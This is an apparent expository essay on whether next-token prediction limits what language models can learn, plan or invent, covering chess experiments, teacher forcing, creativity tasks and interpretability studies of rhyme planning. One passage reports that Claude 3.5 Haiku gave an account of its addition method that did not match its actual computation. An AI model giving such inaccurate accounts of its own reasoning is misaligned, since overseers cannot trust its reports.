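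The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. They found that in common positions, moves varied less in the stronger players' games, which leaves less variation to average out. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are not much evidence. Both models that surpassed their sources reached ratings of only about 1500, so the limit on performance could also come from what such a small network can learn without seeing the board.

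Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model had to estimate what players would do in positions none of them had faced, rather than just count recorded moves. The moves it chose there could be new, but they were still the kind that people at that level make. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

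*CHSM8* (2026) reports a more recent match between a newer chess model, also trained only by prediction, and the older one, which was trained only on games by players rated up to 1500. The newer model won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. A large gap was expected because of the older model's rating limit. The match doesn't test whether either model surpasses its own sources.

### Knowledge scattered among writers

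Voting helps when everyone answers the same questions and makes different mistakes. But people also know different things and tend to write about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to these cases.

Suppose a test consists half of questions about law and half of questions about cryptography. A lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other, so both score 60% overall. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 gets

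$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78.$$

The model scores 78% and beats both writers without any change in temperature. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because the writers no longer supply equal amounts of text on every question. If they did, the model would score 60% again.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

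where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. In other words, experts must tend to write more where they are better. This can overcome even a widely shared mistake. If most people are wrong about a point of law but lawyers write most of the text about it, the lawyers' answer can still win. It will work less well on subjects that everybody likes to write about.

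The researchers tested voting and specialisation with invented facts about fictional people and places, which GPT-2 could not have seen in pretraining. They trained the model on text generated from simulated experts. In the voting test, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely token. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any given question, while the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

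In the specialisation test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. The conditions in both tests were favourable, because the researchers made the mistakes independent in the voting test and tried only fairly strong specialisation in this one. The experiments show that a predictor can do better than its sources in these ways, but not how often these conditions hold in real text.

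A model can also combine facts that no single writer has put together. Suppose one person writes that Mara founded a company, and another that she was born in Tel. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model trained on both statements might predict the answer. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It had learned the separate facts almost perfectly and had seen 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single expert.

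On combinations that no expert knew, the model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which words occur together. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60%. At least one expert had known each of these steps, so the model only had to retrieve the facts in turn. Ordinary prediction can therefore produce a true answer that appears in no earlier text, provided that the training text contains the parts and examples of how to join them.

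### Predicting someone wiser than anyone

Sutskever thought prediction could go further than this. In the same 2023 interview, he told Patel that a good enough model could work out what a person with great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. It would learn how people's thoughts and characteristics lead to what they write, and extrapolate to someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

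There is some evidence that a predictor can do better than its training data when the data include a measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier model that learned to predict recorded sequences of actions labelled with how well they turned out. When its developers asked for a better result than any in the records, it could outperform the best recorded attempt. Most human text has no such label. A user can ask for a brilliant mathematician, but the training text shows only how people write when they are, or pretend to be, brilliant mathematicians.

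Chess also gives a reason for caution, because in one experiment learning to predict top players slightly better did not bring a large gain in skill. *CHSM8* describes versions of a model trained separately on the games of 14 current and historical top players. Thirteen of the versions became better at predicting their player's moves, by at most 3.2 percentage points, but none moved more than 40 rating points from the original model's strength. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever himself raised the possibility that inadequate generalisation helps to explain why models do better on tests than in real use. That doesn't refute his earlier claim, but the extrapolation depends on generalisation.

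Abreu and colleagues leave what they call "skill discovery" outside their framework. The 600-digit product has no popular correct answer to select, and no pair of known facts gives its factors. A model trained on lists of smaller products would be rewarded for learning a general method of factoring, as Yudkowsky says, but it would still have to learn one that works on such a large number. If a model did find the factors, averaging away mistakes and combining what people had written would not explain how.

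## Does learning by next-token prediction limit planning and invention?

Human mistakes limit what a model can learn by predicting human text. Some critics argue that the training method adds another limit. A plan concerns tokens that come much later, so a model that learns to get each next token right might plan badly even if its training text contained no mistakes.

### Do small errors add up?

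Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of one version of this criticism. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $L$ is the number of tokens, then

$$P(\text{no error})=(1-\epsilon)^L.$$

The chance of avoiding every error is about 13% for 200 tokens and about two in a billion for 2,000 tokens.

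The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that each step has only one correct token and that no error can be repaired. A proof can use either "hence" or "so" and still be correct. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of a lasting error in 200 tokens falls from 87% to 18%. Over 2,000 tokens the chance is 86%, so repairing errors at this rate only delays the problem. But if the model can also check its finished answer and start again when the check fails, it needs only about seven attempts on average. An Olympiad proof is far longer than 200 tokens, so the models that reached gold-medal standard must either make errors on much less than 1% of tokens or repair most of them.

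Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reply differently in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. They point out that the argument is about how a model generates text, and is based on the assumption that training has already produced a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Such a model may have learned a good plan and only make mistakes in carrying it out, in which case a program around it could detect them and backtrack. They worry more that, on some tasks, training might never produce an accurate predictor.

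### A shortcut that hides the problem

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the tokens that precede it in the training text, even if it would have written something different. If a text names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the model gives Sydney a higher probability, the model still receives "Canberra" before it predicts the next token. With this method, called teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct beginning of an answer while it learns to predict the rest.

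Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple route-finding task to show how this can go wrong. The map is a star with several arms leading out from a central start, with the goal at the end of one. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and the model has to write the route. For example, one arm might run 7→3→9→4 and another 7→5→2→8. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8.

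This is easy to solve backwards. The only link into 8 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 5, which is linked to the start. The only difficult choice going forwards is the first one, between 3 and 5, because it depends on where each arm ends.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct 5 when it learns to predict 2, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 5. The same trick works for every later token. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to look ahead only from the first step. That step gives very little guidance, because the model must get the whole backward search right before its choice is better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000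 combinations, and getting one nearly right would not lower the loss.

The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The models usually fitted the training examples perfectly, but on the new maps they did no better than choosing an arm at random. The table shows how often the largest model, a pretrained version of GPT-2, found the whole route on maps with short arms.

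| Number of arms | Random choice | Ordinary training | Training with the answer hidden | Route written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To check that the models had learned the trick, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. Except on the 20-arm maps, the models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Small errors hardly mattered, since a small model given the correct first step rarely went wrong, even on very long arms.

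The fourth column shows the results of "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct answer so far with meaningless tokens, so the model has to work out every step from the map alone. The model learned the last steps of the route first and worked back towards the start, as one would expect if it had found the easy solution. But models are hard to train this way. Training failed on maps with 20 arms or very long arms, and it almost always failed for models without pretraining.

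Writing the route backwards worked much more reliably, although it is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can fail when the tokens come in an unhelpful order, not that a next-token predictor can't learn to find a route.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him, and later turns out to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model trained on the finished story only has to predict the explanation from text that already includes the betrayal. It might then learn to generate arbitrary twists and justify them afterwards. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that they did not show the failure in very large models or in ordinary text.

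### Training on several tokens at once

These results date from 2024, and researchers have since developed many alternatives. One group solved the star task with a diffusion model. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) sorts the alternatives into five families, including diffusion and similar methods, models that write a plan before the text, models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, and different network designs.

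The remaining family is multi-token prediction. In the usual design, the network forms one internal summary $h_t$ of the text so far, and several outputs each use it to predict a different future token:

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(x_{t+i}\mid h_t).$$

This rewards the network for having information about later tokens before it writes the first one. But the outputs are chosen independently, so if a text is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A model can avoid this by training on several tokens at once but still writing one at a time. Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in this family, so the idea is no longer limited to toy tasks.

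Wyatt and colleagues blame next-token prediction for many weaknesses of language models, including their trouble saying how many words their reply will contain. But they also cite evidence that the middle layers of an ordinary next-token model can carry information about two or three tokens ahead. So ordinary training can teach a model to look a little way ahead, even though it failed to do so on the star task.

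### Can a next-token learner produce something new?

The star task has one correct answer, while invention usually allows many. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the star experiment, studies tasks with many correct answers. It draws on the work of Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and machines. She distinguished combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways from exploring what a set of rules allows. The experiments leave out a third kind she described, transformative creativity.

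Two tasks involve combining known facts. The researchers compare the first to the riddle "What shoes do spies wear?", whose answer is "sneakers". Shoes and spies have little to do with each other, but both are connected to the answer, which the riddle's writer has to think of before writing the question. In the task, five "parents" each have 500 "children". A valid output names two children of the same parent and then the parent, which corresponds to the riddle's answer. The model isn't given the family tree, so it has to learn which children belong to which parent from 50,000 examples, then produce new pairs of siblings.

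The second task uses a network of 999 points, some joined by lines. The model learns from examples of single lines and complete triangles, then must find triangles it has not seen. To do this, it must combine three lines that fit together. The researchers compare this to finding a feedback loop in biology, or several laws that together produce a contradiction.

In the other two tasks, the model constructs patterns by a rule. It writes a scrambled list of links that, when put in order, form a single circle in one task and a single line in the other. Each pattern joins nine points, chosen from 15 labels. An output counts as new only if its links are scrambled in a new order, because using different labels in an old arrangement is like changing the names in an old plot.

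Nagarajan and colleagues gave each model a score that they call algorithmic creativity:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs that are not in the training data}}{\text{total number of outputs}}.$$

In one of the researchers' examples, a model produces eight outputs. Three are invalid, two are copied from the training data and one repeats another output. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers could check whether outputs were original because they had made all the task's training examples. This is very hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

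Researchers compared ordinary next-token training with a mixture of next-token and teacherless training, using a version of Google's Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Both models still wrote one token at a time. The mixture raised the score on all four tasks, and by nearly five times on the two that involve combining facts. The researchers chose the learning rate to suit the next-token model, so unfair settings probably don't explain the improvement.

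In almost all cases, the next-token models scored badly because they copied training examples, not because they wrote nonsense. On the sibling task, a small next-token model's outputs became more varied as training went on, but its score peaked and then fell because it copied more of them from the training data.

Among models with about 90 million parameters, diffusion models also did up to five times better than models trained on next-token prediction. Teacherless training helped these small models much less, or not at all, which fits its failures on the star task.

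The proposed explanation is again a shortcut. Once the model has seen two siblings, it can easily predict their parent, so training does little to teach it to choose the parent in advance. Without the parent as a guide, it has to learn directly which children can follow each other, and this takes far more data. With five parents and 500 children each, there are 2,500 parent-child links but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings.

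As expected, putting the parent first helped. But the next-token model still scored far below the model with mixed training, so token order doesn't explain the whole gap. In the other three tasks, no part of the answer naturally comes before the rest, so there is no better order to try.

### Randomness before the first word

The sampling loop normally adds randomness when it draws each token. Nagarajan and colleagues tried adding it at the start instead. They put an unrelated string of ten random capital letters in front of every training example. To get a new output, they gave the model a new string.

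With these strings, called seeds, the models produced varied and original outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Without seeds, the Gemma models scored close to zero even with random sampling, because they kept producing the same output.

One possible reason is that the seed lets the model settle on one idea before it starts. A model that relies on randomness at each token must keep many possible ideas open and work out the combined probability of the next token under all of them. This would be like choosing the first word of the riddle while still considering every possible punchline. This explanation is speculative, and the researchers say they do not understand why meaningless strings work so well.

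Seeds made outputs more varied but did not reduce copying, while the teacherless mixture did reduce it. In some of the small-model tests, part of the seeds' advantage came from a common setting that limits ordinary sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Seeds did not help diffusion models, and they made no difference when GPT models summarised news articles.

### How far do toy tasks speak for large models?

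Failure on a minimal task doesn't guarantee failure on more complex ones, though Nagarajan and colleagues argue that it does. A large model might have learned the missing skill from other text, or it might write out a plan before it answers, and the minimal tasks allow neither. The researchers leave reasoning models out of their argument, but they question whether spelling out one candidate after another is an efficient way to search when there are too many to list.

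Their evidence from ordinary text is also much weaker. When they trained GPT-2 models to summarise news, the multi-token method made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one dataset. On another dataset the effect was not always noticeable, and smaller models showed no consistent gain.

The sibling task also shows that next-token prediction does not inherently reward copying. The correct distribution gives every valid answer the same probability, and the training data contain only a small fraction of those answers. A perfect predictor would therefore produce a new answer more than 90% of the time. The next-token models copied because they had not learned this distribution well from their training examples. The researchers expect the gap between the methods to shrink with enough data, whereas on the star task more data would not remove the shortcut.

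These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn tasks that need a hidden plan. They don't show how often large models face such tasks without having learned a way to handle them. They also test only a modest kind of novelty, since a new pair of siblings follows the same pattern as the old ones. Finding one is more like writing a new riddle of a familiar type than inventing a new method of factoring.

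### If the training text shows the working

Next-token predictors can learn more when the training text spells out the hidden plan. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total.

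This is surprising because a linear rule can't even decide whether exactly one of two switches is on. Either switch alone must push the total over the threshold for "yes", so turning on both pushes it further over, when the answer should be "no". The model can solve this if it first writes two intermediate tokens.

| Switch A | Switch B | First token: is at least one on? | Second token: are both on? | Answer: is exactly one on? |
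|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule can produce each of these tokens. The first token is 1 if the total is at least one and 0 otherwise, the second is 1 if the total is at least two and 0 otherwise, and the answer is the first minus the second. Any efficient computation can be broken into a manageable number of such steps, so a model can carry it out by writing down the result of each one. Teacher forcing now helps, because it shows the learner the correct result of each step before the learner has to predict the next.

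The proof also handles compounding error by requiring enough training data to bring the error rate for each token down to $\epsilon/T$, which keeps the chance of any error in $T$ tokens below $\epsilon$. For a 1% chance of error over 200 tokens, each token may be wrong only 0.005% of the time. The proof therefore requires more data for longer chains. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the model applies the same rule at every step, the number of training examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain.

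Malach trained a fairly simple network with 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out every step of long multiplication. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. In an earlier study, GPT-4, a far more general model, got 5.3%. The comparison is dated, but it shows how much the written steps can help.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The training texts must contain the intermediate steps of a working method, and some predictor of the chosen type must be able to get every token in them right. New questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions, and the model must always take its most likely token. Malach acknowledges that texts with these steps might be costly or even impossible to obtain.

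This is compatible with the failure on the star task, where the model had to choose the first step of the route before writing anything that would help it choose. If the training answers gave the route backwards and then forwards, each token would be easy to predict from the ones before it.

The theorem helps less with the 600-digit product. It covers only functions that a computer can calculate efficiently, and nobody has published a way to factor such numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer. Even if an efficient method exists, whoever wrote out its steps for the training text would already have discovered it. The theorem therefore removes a supposed limit on what next-token predictors can be taught, but it doesn't explain how a model could find a method that nobody has shown it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps.

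### Does the training leave a trace in behaviour?

A model could learn to do a task and still keep tendencies from pretraining. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compare this with human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

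One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it requires only counting back, so a strange sentence should be no harder than an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

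The errors can be fluent. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". To see how this might happen, suppose the model's reading of the letters favours the correct answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times more likely as ordinary text. If the model combines the two, it will favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

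GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. The message about the apocalypse used a shift of 12 places. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is more than 100 times as common on the internet. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues attributed these effects to next-word prediction. Their results fit that explanation well, because they had predicted the pattern in advance. But they did not separately test the effect of instruction tuning, so later training could have caused some of the effects.

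A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. That gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's 38, although o1 got far more of the unlikely answers right. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

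How common a task was mattered much less for o1 than for earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. A difference appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, it was still 99.9% accurate but used far more tokens.

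McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for likely text might enter in two places. The model could slip towards a familiar phrase while writing its reasoning, or it could favour a line of reasoning because its answer looks plausible. They also suggest giving models tools that don't depend on probability, such as the ability to run code. A short program can decode any shift cipher perfectly, so a newer model that uses such a program could get every message right even if its network still had the same preference.

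The accuracies for GPT-4 and o1 date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is in the models of 2026. The effect matters for invention because a correct answer that nobody expects may well be unlikely text. The preference for likely text lowered o1's accuracy, but the model still decoded nearly half of the least likely messages.

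## What happens inside the network, and does it settle the description?

McCoy and colleagues used GPT-4's mistakes to infer how it decodes a cipher. Researchers can also examine a network directly by recording the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing its probabilities. If a model did nothing but guess the next word, those numbers would contain no information about a rhyme seven words away.

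### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The training loss covers every token in a text, so training can strengthen a computation at one token because that computation improves a prediction several tokens later.

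A model's activations can contain information about a later word without the model using it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the generated text changes.

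A model may not be planning even if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require the representation to cause the model to write both the later word (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, that is forward planning. But the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital, so there is probably no backward planning.

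In 2024, Wu and colleagues studied whether models compute information specifically for later tokens or only as a by-product of predicting the next one. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps a model predict both the next word and words a page later, so it can have information about later words without computing it specifically for them. Hanna and Ameisen note that this earlier work concentrated on representations that don't help with the next token. Their definition of planning also covers representations that do, such as a representation of the planned word "accountant" that makes the model write "an" instead of "a".

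### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning comes from verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a network respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original network.

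Researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the words before it to match, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal. In another test, they suppressed both rhymes and injected a feature for "green". This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

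The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote about "the meadow's verdant green" or "a lone white rabbit" instead of the peaceful night. Some of the successes were clumsy, such as a line about a bot named Claude that became "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't lead up to "green".

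The study shows that this kind of planning can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. This may be because the model doesn't always plan, or because the substitute network lacks features for some words. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked.

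### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so several have looked for rhyme planning in models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 of them, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used a much simpler intervention. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 105 opening lines. To move a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activations at the end of the lines with each sound and took the difference:

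$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}).$$

They added this vector at one token near the end of a new first line, then let the model write the second line. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the change. Other words in the second line changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the vector added it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

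Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The subject of the poem could explain part of this, since a first line about the night makes "light" a likely word anyway. But the result was similar for lines written with an added vector, which changed the rhyme while the first line stayed the same.

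Base models showed some planning, so pretraining alone can produce it. Planning was generally stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given 985 first lines, the largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time, but it usually began that line with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that detect line endings in verse became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

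When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the line also changed, but with the new rhyme features still active, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original middle as from the changed one. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so their different methods probably explain some of the disagreement.

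The evidence is clearer over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Turning off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising those features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. Maar and colleagues found similar effects on "a" and "an" in all 23 models they studied.

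Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used two small base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, to try to repeat the test in which Claude's rhyme could be changed only at the line break. In one example, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only at the last of 31 positions. The effect was also greatest at the last position in 95 of 136 tests on Gemma.

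Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. He corrected that in July 2026, because the last position comes immediately before the rhyme word and further experiments showed that changes at the line break had no effect in these models. We would also expect a strong effect just before the word if a model chose its rhyme at the last moment, so this result is much weaker evidence of planning than the Claude result.

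### Calculations behind ordinary text

Besides planning, a network can work through intermediate steps before it produces its probabilities. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside this two-step route.

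To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the answer was near 92 and another to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This was plausible text about addition, but it did not match the computation the model had used.

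The features that add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in ordinary text. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing them with features for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting ordinary text can require abilities that have little to do with word frequencies.

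Line breaks are an even clearer case, because a line break is itself a token and predicting it is literally next-token prediction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the end of each line in fixed-width text. If each line can hold 80 characters and the current line has 72, a short word still fits, but "encyclopedia" has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to know how long each token is, add up the lengths and compare the total with the width.

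Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents a running count of characters as a position along a curve in its activation space. Families of features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of the calculation.

A circle gives a simplified picture of how turning a curve can compare two lengths. Let $c$ be the number of characters so far and $w$ the width of the line, and place them on the circle at angles $\omega c$ and $\omega w$. If an attention head turns the first point by a further angle $\omega d$, the match between the two points is

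$$\cos\big(\omega(w-c-d)\big).$$

The match is largest when exactly $d$ characters are left. Suppose a full turn of the circle stands for 100 characters. With 72 of 80 characters used, a head that turns the point by 8 characters gets a perfect match of 1, while one that turns it by 20 gets 0.73. The model could combine the outputs of several such heads to work out how much room is left.

The actual curves are more complicated. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes them as helices in six dimensions. It suggests that the network uses six because one dimension would not be precise enough and a separate dimension for each possible count would be wasteful.

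T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models on the line-break task and recovered features that track the position in the line. It found that size alone did not determine how well a model did. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on such labels without testing what the features do.

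A model that produces a line break is predicting the next token, but this description leaves out the counting and comparing it does to get the prediction right.

### Concepts ready to be put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a more general structure. The researchers used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it has not written them yet. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

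Anthropic reports that these representations carry intermediate steps in multi-step tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than other activity in the network. For example, the model can use an active "France" representation in the J-space to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

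The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. Their questions to one of the Anthropic researchers led to some changes in the ongoing study. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model and notes that the work neither shows nor rules out that Claude has experiences.

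Fluent conversation and multi-step reasoning both end in next-token probabilities, but blocking the J-space damaged the reasoning and left the conversation largely intact. Calling both of them prediction hides this difference. The lens is designed to find concepts that affect what the model says, so it could miss computation that is harder to put into words.

### Looking ahead is part of predicting well

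None of this shows that the models are doing something other than predicting. Suppose that 70% of writers who begin "Someone who handles financial records is" go on to write "an accountant", and the other 30% write "a bookkeeper". The correct probability of "an" is then 0.7, and the obvious way to work it out is to consider which noun is coming. In general,

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{z}p(x_{t+1},z\mid x_{\le t}),$$

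where $z$ stands for everything that could follow the next token. The probability of the next token is a sum over possible futures. A model doesn't have to carry out this sum, and for a common phrase it could just learn how often each word comes next. In an unfamiliar sentence, representing the likely noun is a better way to get the article right.

Poets choose the words in the middle of a line to suit its rhyme, so a good predictor of poetry should represent the likely rhymes early. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, which looks as much like forecasting two possible endings as choosing one. Forecasts and plans are hard to tell apart when the model writes the text itself, because its forecast of the ending influences the words that lead there.

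The internal evidence therefore refutes the claim that guessing the next word is all that happens inside the model. It doesn't refute the claims that the model outputs one token at a time and that it learned to do so by matching text, because both can be true of a model that also works out a rhyme or a sum internally.

### Does the training objective describe the network?

These findings support Millière and Buckner's charge that many sceptics commit the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of treating the pretraining objective as a full account of what the trained model does. In their 2024 paper, they imagine writing out an entire network as one mathematical function. The function would be complete and accurate, but it would not explain why a particular prompt gets a particular answer. Saying that the model predicts tokens does not explain this either. With an explanation of the mechanism,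 we can work out what to change to get a different answer, as when suppressing "rabbit" in the rhyme study produced "habit".

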